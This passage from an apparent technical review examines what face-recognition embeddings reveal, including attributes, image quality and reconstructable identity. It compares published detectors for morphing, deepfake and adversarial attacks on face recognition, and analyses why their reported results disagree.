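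In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) avoided the overlap by testing on people who were not in the training data. They trained a neural network to predict 113 labels from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. Of these labels, 40 come from CelebA and 73 from LFW, and some attributes appear in both sets. They report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without an attribute, so guessing scores 50% however rare the attribute is. The table shows some of the CelebA results.

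| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Blurry photograph | 74.3% | 68.2% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Glasses and hats, which a person can take off, were much easier to predict from the features than the shape of the face. Terhörst and colleagues predicted 39 labels with an accuracy above 90%. For another 35, accuracy passed 90% only on the half of the photographs where the classifier was most confident.

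Some of these scores may reflect correlations between attributes. Nearly all the CelebA faces with lipstick are women's, for instance, so a classifier could predict lipstick fairly well from sex alone. Such a correlation is less likely to explain the score for glasses.

Blur and lighting are more like an attack than hats are, because they are properties of the image rather than the person. The classifier predicted them poorly. On LFW, its accuracy for blur was 61.4% with FaceNet and 57.2% with ArcFace. This partly supports Deb and colleagues' view, at least for embeddings.

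But Terhörst and colleagues warn that an attribute may be present even if a classifier fails to find it. The pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or there may be too few training examples. In their results, the classifier recognised sex from ArcFace embeddings with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on LFW, where it had far fewer examples. With FaceNet embeddings, accuracy hardly changed, from 98.9% to 98.3%, so the LFW photographs did show people's sex clearly enough. The lower ArcFace score is probably because sex was harder to learn from its embeddings with little data.

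### Quality in the length of the vector

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of an embedding, which leaves the length free to carry something else. Parde and colleagues noticed that images with short feature vectors tended to be blurred, badly lit or partly hidden. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, trained a network to use length in this way on purpose. They changed the ArcFace loss to

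$$L=L_{\text{ArcFace}}\big(m(a)\big)+\lambda\,g(a)$$

where $a$ is the length of the vector and the first term is the usual ArcFace loss with a margin of $m(a)$. This margin grows with length, so a longer vector carries a larger handicap. The penalty $g(a)$ shrinks with length, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A clear photograph already lies close to its person's centre and far from the others, so the handicap costs it little and a long vector gives the lowest loss. For a poor photograph the handicap is expensive, and a short vector is better.

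To test whether vector length measures photograph quality, Meng and colleagues discarded the photographs with the shortest vectors and counted how many same-person pairs among the rest still failed to match. They repeated this with six other quality measures on three face sets, and vector length gave the lowest error curves throughout. Recognition did not get worse, as MagFace scored 99.83% on LFW and their own ArcFace network scored 99.81%.

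This result shows that one embedding can serve both identity and something else, but not that ordinary training produces such an embedding. In the ArcFace network, embedding length varied widely among easily recognised photographs. Poor photographs also tend to have short embeddings, so a detector that relied on length would flag many genuine photographs.

### Searching and redrawing faces from embeddings

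Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, read attributes without training any attribute classifiers. Using photographs embedded by both an FR network and CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, they fitted one linear map from the FR embeddings to the CLIP embeddings. The map lets users search a gallery of face embeddings with a phrase such as "a person wearing eyeglasses".

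Rubab and colleagues tested 22 such searches on CelebA, using people who were not in the data used to fit the map. They scored the searches by mean average precision, which is 1 if every face that fits the phrase ranks above every face that doesn't. ArcFace embeddings scored 0.457, and embeddings from a transformer version of AdaFace scored 0.542. CLIP's own embeddings, computed directly from the photographs, scored 0.555, and a random map scored 0.202. They point out that a fixed linear map adds no information about the person, so the attributes must already have been in the face embedding.

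They also passed the mapped embeddings to an image generator. Across seven attributes, including glasses, beard and expression, the images generated from ArcFace embeddings matched the originals 80.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a random map. However, the images kept very little of the person's identity. Their average similarity to the originals, measured by ArcFace, was only 0.06, compared with 0.49 for two real photographs of the same person. This loss was largely due to the generator, since images generated from CLIP's own embeddings reached only 0.11.

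In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) reconstructed faces with a generator designed to preserve identity. They trained a small network to translate embeddings into the generator's input format, then checked whether four other FR networks matched the generated faces to the right people. For one ordinary FR network, 83.7% of the generated faces matched, compared with 7.5% without the translation. This shows that the embeddings keep identity in a usable form, but the test counts only matches, so it doesn't measure what else they keep.

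The same experiments show why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. Han and colleagues included FR networks meant to protect users' privacy. On one of them, HFCF, the earlier reconstruction method MAP2V succeeded 28.0% of the time, while the new method reached 83.1%. Anyone who had tried only MAP2V might have concluded that most of the information was gone.

Other work also suggests that identity dominates face features. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) mapped which parts of a photograph mattered most to nine FR networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps overlapped by 0.32 to 0.57 for two photographs of the same person and by 0.04 to 0.13 for photographs of different people. But the method builds its maps from the features that make two photographs of one person similar, so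 it would tend to miss features that carry other information.

### Detecting morphs with a trusted photograph

A morph blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. In many countries, applicants supply their own passport photograph. A wanted person can therefore have an accomplice apply with a morph of the two of them, and then travel on the accomplice's passport.

A single-image detector has only the passport photograph and looks for blending artefacts, such as smoothed skin or faint double edges around the pupils and nostrils. A differential detector also has a trusted photograph, such as one taken live at the border. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, computed embeddings of both photographs with an existing FR network and trained a classifier on the pair. The classifier's equal error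 rate, the error rate at the cut-off where false alarms and missed morphs are equally common, was below 3%.

They chose FR features because printing, scanning and compressing a passport photograph can remove blending artefacts, and a detector trained on artefacts can overfit to one morphing program. An existing FR network was not trained on morphs, so its features can't be fitted to any program's artefacts. The test set included four morphing programs, printed and scanned pictures, and live photographs with varied poses and lighting.

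The embedding helps detect a morph because the morph has to match two people. Suppose the accomplice's and the wanted person's embeddings are at right angles, and the morph's embedding mixes them in the same proportions as the picture. An equal blend then has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A blend that is 70% accomplice has a similarity of 0.92 to the accomplice and 0.39 to the wanted person. Both similarities would pass the ArcFace threshold of 0.36 that Deb and colleagues used, but 0.39 is low for two photographs of the same person, and a detector can use that to flag the morph.

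Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, tested how well this similarity alone detects morphs. On FRLL-Morphs, a set of morphs made with five methods, a cut-off on plain cosine similarity gave an equal error rate of 0.4%. That figure is imprecise because the set has only 102 genuine comparisons, so a single false alarm raises the false alarm rate by about 1 percentage point. On the harder FEI Morph set, the equal error rate was 1.7% when the wanted person stood at the camera and 15% when the accomplice did. Some of the FEI morphs are 70% accomplice, so they differ little from the accomplice's face.

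Jin and colleagues tried to get more out of the comparison by morphing the passport photograph again, this time with the live one. Their score is

$$\Delta s=\cos(F_L,F_{Re})-\cos(F_D,F_L)$$

where $F_D$, $F_L$ and $F_{Re}$ are the embeddings of the document photograph, the live photograph and the new morph. For a genuine passport, all three show the same person and the score should be close to zero. If the document is already a morph, the second blend pulls it towards the live person and the similarity rises. With the equal blend above, it would go from 0.71 to 0.92.

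One reason to expect only a modest gain is that if the new embedding always lay exactly halfway between the other two, the second similarity would follow from the first and add no information. The best of three blending methods lowered the overall error rate on FEI Morph from 11% to 7.2%, but another raised it to 17%.

Some methods combine identity features with a search for artefacts. The next table gives equal error rates that Jin and colleagues compiled for an earlier version of FEI Morph. Results other than their own come from earlier publications, which may have used slightly different test pairs.

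| Method | Evidence used | Accomplice at camera | Wanted person at camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherhag and colleagues | Difference between embeddings | 17.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Borghi and colleagues | Identity and artefacts | 15.3% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Di Domenico and colleagues | Identity and artefacts | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Identity and artefacts | 7.8% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
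| Jin and colleagues | Change in similarity | 9.9% | 1.0% | 6.6% |

All three methods that also used artefacts did better than the embedding difference when the accomplice stood at the camera, where the identity mismatch is smallest. When the wanted person stood there, the results were mixed, and a method that uses only similarity scored best. On AMSL, a set of evenly blended morphs, the embedding difference already had an error rate of 0.1%, and Borghi and colleagues' method did no better.

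None of these methods would be easy to use at a border. With the cut-off set to miss only 1% of the FEI morphs, the embedding difference flagged 69% of genuine passports, and Liu and colleagues' method flagged 23%.

The success of FR features in detecting morphs is compatible with Deb and colleagues' claim, because the detector mainly uses identity information, which they agree the features contain. A network can also learn to treat morphs differently from ordinary photographs. In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025) trained an FR network with two classification layers, and labelled each morph as one of its two people in the first layer and as the other in the second. They used a separate margin for morphs to control how closely a morph's features gather around either person. They report that the network became harder to fool with morphs.

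### Deepfakes and adversarial faces

Given a trusted photograph for comparison, a detector checks whether two pictures show the same person instead of searching one picture for traces of manipulation. Whether this helps depends on how the manipulation affects identity.

Comparing a deepfake's embedding with that of a trusted photograph of the person it appears to show should work best on poor face swaps and worst on edits that leave the identity unchanged. A face swap puts one person's face on another's head, usually to make viewers believe they are seeing the first person. If the swap is good, its embedding will be close to that person's, and the comparison will reveal no mismatch. A cruder swap may keep some of the second person's identity and, like a morph, fall short of a normal match. Other deepfakes change only a real person's expression or lip movements. The identity is then correct,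 so the evidence has to come from artefacts or from the way the face moves.

Whether a comparison can reveal an adversarial impersonation depends on the reference photograph. The attack makes the altered picture match the victim, so comparing it with the victim's enrolled photograph will show no mismatch, but comparing it with a separate, unaltered photograph of the attacker would. Unlike a morph, an impersonation has to match only one person, so it need not leave even a partial mismatch with the enrolled photograph, which is the one the system normally checks.

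An obfuscated picture of a person and an ordinary picture of a stranger both fail to match the person's enrolled photograph. If an official had watched the enrolled person being photographed, the picture could not be of a stranger, and the mismatch would suggest that the picture was manipulated or unusually poor.

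## Why the published results disagree

The best version of Massoli and colleagues' detector had an average AUC of 0.96 on targeted attacks. When Deb and colleagues tested the same design for FaceGuard, its accuracy averaged about 70%. The two experiments used different attacks, people and measures, and possibly different networks, and neither paper varied these one at a time. Still, the published numbers explain a good part of the gap.

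### How the experiments differ

The table compares the main tests of detectors that use FR features.

| Test | Change to the photograph | Aim | People in the test | Measure | Features from the attacked network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goswami detector, distortions | Visible | Untargeted | New | Accuracy | No network attacked |
| Goswami detector, DeepFool and universal perturbation | Small | Untargeted | New | Accuracy | No, attacks computed on ImageNet |
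| Massoli detector, attacks on labels | Small to moderate | Both | Same 500 | AUC | Yes |
| Massoli detector, copied features | Small | Both | Same 500 | AUC | Yes |
| FaceGuard comparison | Small, plus warps and edited attributes | Untargeted (obfuscation) | New | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Very small, plus make-up | Mostly not stated | Not stated | AUC | Probably |

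Testing on people who weren't in the training data can't fully explain why the results disagree. The Goswami detector scored above 99% on PaSC with VGG-Face after training on a different data set with different people. But the distortions in that test were easy to see, and the detector's accuracy fell to between 50% and 64% on faint attacks it hadn't been trained on.

The aim of the attack probably matters more. Averaged over the three attacks on labels, the best Massoli detector had an AUC of 0.960 for targeted attacks and 0.819 for untargeted ones. The FaceGuard tests contained only obfuscation attacks, which don't have to impersonate a chosen person, so 0.819 is the fairer figure to compare with FaceGuard's 70%. The comparison is still inexact, because an untargeted attack on labels can stop at the nearest wrong label, while an obfuscation attack has to push the embedding away from the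 person's own pictures.

### How an AUC compares with an accuracy

An AUC of 0.82 sounds much better than an accuracy of 70%, but the two can describe nearly the same detector. Suppose the scores of genuine and adversarial photographs follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\Big),\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\Phi\!\Big(\frac d2\Big)$$

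The second formula assumes equal numbers of both kinds of photograph and a cut-off halfway between the averages. An AUC of 0.960 gives $d = 2.48$ and an accuracy of at most 89%. An AUC of 0.819 gives $d = 1.29$ and an accuracy of at most 74%, only four points above the FaceGuard result.

A badly placed cut-off lowers accuracy further and leaves the AUC unchanged. With $d = 2.48$, a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations too high would pass 99.7% of genuine photographs but catch only 40% of adversarial ones, for an accuracy of 70%. A detector with an AUC of 0.96 could therefore have produced the figure in FaceGuard. These conversions are only a rough guide, because real scores need not follow bell curves. Deb and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector. They trained on one face set and tested on another, which can shift the scores. The paper gives no AUCs, so nobody knows how well the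 0.5 cut-off suited each detector.

### Which network supplied the features

The attacks in the FaceGuard tests targeted ArcFace. Deb and colleagues ran the earlier detectors using the designers' public code and new training data. For the Massoli detector, they link to the same repository as Massoli and colleagues, who used an SE-ResNet-50 in their experiments. If Deb and colleagues changed only the training data, the Massoli detector examined features from the SE-ResNet-50, not ArcFace. But they don't name the network they used for it, and they give no code link for the Goswami detector, so the paper doesn't show where either detector's features came from.

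The meaning of the low scores depends on whether the features came from a network that the attacks fooled. An attack has to change every layer of the network it fools, but it may have little effect on another network. In the AdvFaces tests, for example, PGD hardly affected one commercial system. If the attacks did not fool the network that supplied the features, poor detection would be weak evidence about the features of a network they did fool.

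Changing the training data may also have altered the detector itself. The original design used 8,000 distances to 500 people. CASIA-WebFace has more than 10,000 people, so the same design would give more than 160,000 distances, none of them to anyone in the LFW test. Deb and colleagues do not say how they chose the reference points.

### What changing the training attacks did

The strongest evidence against Deb and colleagues' conclusion about features is in the supplement to their FaceGuard paper. They trained the earlier detectors on only the three gradient-based attacks, on only the three learned attacks, and on all six. The table gives accuracy on LFW for the LSTM version of the Massoli detector and for the pixel classifier of Gong, Wang and Ku.

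| Detector and training attacks | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient-based | 74.61 | 86.43 | 94.73 | 62.43 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| LSTM, learned | 52.74 | 54.84 | 65.43 | 81.42 | 92.62 | 96.76 |
| LSTM, all six | 71.53 | 76.43 | 88.32 | 75.43 | 53.76 | 55.22 |
| Pixels, gradient-based | 94.51 | 92.21 | 94.12 | 68.63 | 50.00 | 50.21 |
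| Pixels, all six | 98.94 | 97.91 | 95.87 | 92.69 | 99.92 | 99.92 |

After training on learned attacks, the LSTM was right 92.6% of the time on GFLM and 96.8% on SemanticAdv. Adding three more attacks to its training cut these scores almost to chance. SmartBox has the same score for each attack in all three parts of the supplement, which confirms that the scores are listed under the right attacks even though the column order changes between parts.

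These accuracies also limit how often the LSTM could have raised false alarms. Every test used the same 9,164 genuine photographs, and accuracy is the average of two shares:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of attacks caught}+\text{share of genuine photographs passed})$$

The LSTM trained on learned attacks had an accuracy of 96.76% on SemanticAdv, so even if it caught every SemanticAdv face, it passed at least 93.5% of genuine photographs. By the same reasoning, it caught at least 85% of GFLM faces. The features therefore held enough information to detect most of the warped GFLM faces while wrongly flagging at most 6.5% of genuine ones.

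The DeepFool score of the LSTM trained on all six attacks implies that it passed at least 76.6% of genuine photographs, and therefore that it caught at most 31% of GFLM faces. It failed by missing attacks, which is evidence against the explanation that training on many more altered than genuine photographs taught it to flag nearly everything.

On every attack, the LSTM trained on all six also did worse than the version trained only on the three attacks of that kind. An operator could run both specialised versions and flag a photograph if either one does. For each attack, this would catch at least as many adversarial photographs as the better version alone, and the false alarm rate could not exceed the sum of the two versions' rates. The version trained on gradient-based attacks flagged at most 10.5% of genuine photographs, so adding it would lower accuracy on the learned attacks by at most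 5.3 points. Adding the other version would lower accuracy on the gradient-based attacks by at most 3.2 points. Average accuracy over all six attacks would then be at least 83.5%, compared with 70.1% for the LSTM trained on all six.

This calculation assumes that a single trained detector produced each row. If so, the same distances supported a much better detector than the one in the main comparison, and training is the more likely cause of the near-chance scores on GFLM and SemanticAdv. The combination would still do worse than the pixel classifier, which improved on every attack when Deb and colleagues trained it on all six. The features, or at least the distances computed from them, were harder to use than the pixels.

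Other results from the main comparison also fit this reading. The Goswami detector, trained on all six attacks, was right 81.1% of the time on SemanticAdv, compared with 55.2% for the LSTM. It scored only 53.0% on GFLM, but some detectors that don't use FR features also scored low there. One based on transformed versions of the image scored 51.7%, and one based on steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in pictures, scored 59.0%.

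The LSTM may have learned to detect image-processing artifacts unrelated to fooling ArcFace. GFLM resamples the whole picture when it warps the face, and SemanticAdv passes the picture through a generative model. Both steps could leave such artifacts, and a detector that found them would score just as well.

### Pixel detectors also miss unseen attacks

Both versions in the table that were trained only on gradient-based attacks scored about 50% on GFLM and SemanticAdv, so poor transfer to new attacks is not unique to FR features. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied transfer in more detail. They trained XceptionNet, an ordinary image network, on genuine faces and faces from a single attack, then tested it on 1,000 faces from each of several attacks. DIM and TIM are gradient-based attacks designed to transfer between networks, and Adv-Makeup uses a generative network. The table below shows the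 percentage of adversarial faces detected.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on DIM | Trained on TIM | Trained on Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 71.3 | 22.1 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 19.9 |
| DIM | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 19.5 |
| TIM | 49.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 93.2 | 23.2 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |

The 0% for Adv-Makeup and the 50% for GFLM in FaceGuard's tests can reflect the same failure, because the first was measured only on adversarial faces and the second on both adversarial and genuine faces.

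The two groups also disagree about pixel detectors. In a FaceGuard experiment, a classifier trained on FGSM failed to detect PGD, whereas a similarly trained one in this table caught 99.9% of PGD faces. Attack strength may be part of the reason. Every attack in the table could change each pixel value by at most 5 levels out of 255. When Wang and colleagues varied the limit for FGSM alone, they found that a detector could miss a fainter version of the attack it trained on. A detector trained at 10 levels caught 66.2% of faces altered by 5 levels and 0.8% of those altered by 3. One trained at 3 levels caught at least 95% of faces altered by 3 levels or more, and 86.8% of those altered by 2.

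### Training on artificial changes

Wang and colleagues tried to solve the transfer problem by training without any attacks. They altered half of the genuine training faces themselves, in three ways:

- They gave each pixel its own random change of up to 5 levels.
- They gave small blocks of neighbouring pixels the same random change.
- They pasted small patches of smoothly varying colour near sharp edges around the eyes, nose and mouth, where attacks with generative networks tend to leave odd colours.

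The detector divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and bases its decision on the most suspicious region, so averaging does not hide a small patch of strange colour. Training also includes artificial outliers at the edge of the distribution of genuine faces, which tighten the boundary around those faces. The next table gives AUCs on CelebA-HQ. The first and last rows use the full detector, and the others use a plain XceptionNet.

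| Training examples | FGSM | TIM | TIPIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM faces | 1.000 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Random change per pixel | 0.996 | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Random change per block | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Colour patches | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.897 |

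Each artificial change helped most with the attacks it resembled. Random changes to single pixels were enough to detect FGSM almost perfectly but were useless against Adv-Makeup. Blocks worked best on TIM, and colour patches worked best on the two generative attacks.

The method was trained on harmless random changes labelled as adversarial, so it detects added patterns whether or not they would fool an FR network. Most of the gradient-based test faces were also harmless, since attacks limited to 5 levels rarely fooled ArcFace. At 10 levels, DIM succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, but FGSM succeeded in only about 5%, even at 20 levels and with the stricter of two thresholds. FGSM was far more damaging in the FaceGuard tests, where ArcFace matched only 26% of the attacked pairs. Two papers can therefore both report results on "FGSM faces" when one paper's faces fool the network much more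 often than the other's.

This detector failed on CelebA-HQ after training on LFW, while FaceGuard's detector did well on three new face sets. The amount of training data may help explain the difference, because FaceGuard trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 37 times as many photographs as LFW. However, the two detectors also differ in design.

### The feature detectors in the same study

On LFW, the Mahalanobis method's AUC ranged from 0.866 on TIPIM to 0.952 on FGSM. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was trained on FGSM faces but reached only 0.767 on that attack, so transferring to other attacks was not its main problem. SID, which looks for inconsistent responses after a wavelet transform, was also trained on FGSM and did have trouble transferring. It scored 0.997 on FGSM but between 0.722 and 0.901 on the other seven attacks.

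How much we can learn about face features from these scores again depends on which network supplied the features. Wang and colleagues attacked ArcFace. They describe LID and SID as using features from the FR network, and they list the Mahalanobis method among those that need access to it. ArcFace is therefore the likely source, but they do not name the network for any of these methods. They also describe the Mahalanobis method as relying on outputs from a "backbone", their word for XceptionNet in their own detector. If XceptionNet supplied the features, the AUC of about 0.9 would not be evidence about FR features.

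### A later comparison

In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a test of a new pixel detector trained with a method they call perturbation forgery, which generates varied training examples from one known attack, FGSM. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to the noise that FGSM adds to 1,000 images. In each round of training, they randomly shift that distribution, draw new noise from it, keep the noise only in small, detailed areas of the picture, and add it to half of the genuine photographs.

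| Detector | TIPIM | Stickers | Glasses | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.697 | 0.510 | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| LiBRe | 0.535 | 0.974 | 0.814 | 0.999 |
| 2023 pixel detector | 0.926 | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.986 |
| Perturbation forgery (pixels) | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LiBRe, which measures disagreement among copies of a network's last block, performed close to chance on TIPIM and almost perfectly on masks. Researchers who tested only masks would have concluded that features reveal attacks, the opposite of what they would have concluded from TIPIM alone. As in the earlier study, though, the paper doesn't specify which network supplied the features for LID and LiBRe in the face tests.

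The agreement between the two studies is also weaker support than it looks, because the later paper probably reuses the earlier paper's measurements. Its scores for LID and the 2023 detector on stickers, glasses and masks match the earlier scores to within rounding. However, the earlier paper names VGGFace2 as the source of the faces, while the later paper names LFW.

### How hard the attacker tries

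Papers also differ in whether the attacker knows about the detector, and even small choices in how they test an informed attacker can reverse the result. In the journal version of their paper, Massoli and colleagues gave the attacker full access to their detector. The attacker still copied another person's features but also tried to lower the detector's score. This tests an informed attacker on faces more directly than FaceGuard's ablation does.

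| Weight on evading the detector | Evasion at 5 levels | At 7 levels | At 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the weight on copying features | 22.6% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Ten times as large | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The detector seems fairly robust with equal weights, but it hardly ever works with the larger weight, which also made the changes slightly visible in a few pictures. The first row alone would have been misleading.

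Wang and colleagues tested the perturbation forgery detector against an informed attacker on CIFAR-10 and reported AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92. They describe this as robustness, but they used only equal weights, and the Massoli results suggest that a larger weight on evasion might have lowered the AUCs considerably.

### Missing controls

Several experiments would separate the possible causes, and the face studies compared here do not include them:

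- Random noise of the same size as the attack, counted as genuine. Feinman and colleagues did this for objects. For faces, *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* did the reverse and counted random bit noise as an attack, so a detector could score well by recognising noise.
- Harmless versions of the learned attacks. A researcher could warp faces as GFLM does, or edit hair colour with SemanticAdv's generative model, without trying to fool the network. If the detector flagged these pictures as often as the real attacks, it would be responding to the processing.
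- Separate scores for successful and failed attacks. Many of the altered faces in these tests did not fool ArcFace, and an average over all of them hides whether detection is better or worse for the dangerous ones.
- The same classifier on different inputs. Training it on the pixels, on the activations of the attacked network and on those of a second FR network would show how much the choice of input matters. The attacks, people and training procedure would have to stay the same.
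- Known and new people in one test. The Massoli detector could examine both people who have reference points and people who don't, with the same attacks. This would measure directly how much the fixed set of 500 people contributed to its original scores.
- An AUC and a false-positive rate alongside every accuracy. On GFLM, the LSTM trained on all six attacks was right 53.8% of the time. With bell-shaped scores, that fits an AUC of 0.57 if it flagged 20% of genuine photographs, or 0.88 if it flagged 0.1%.
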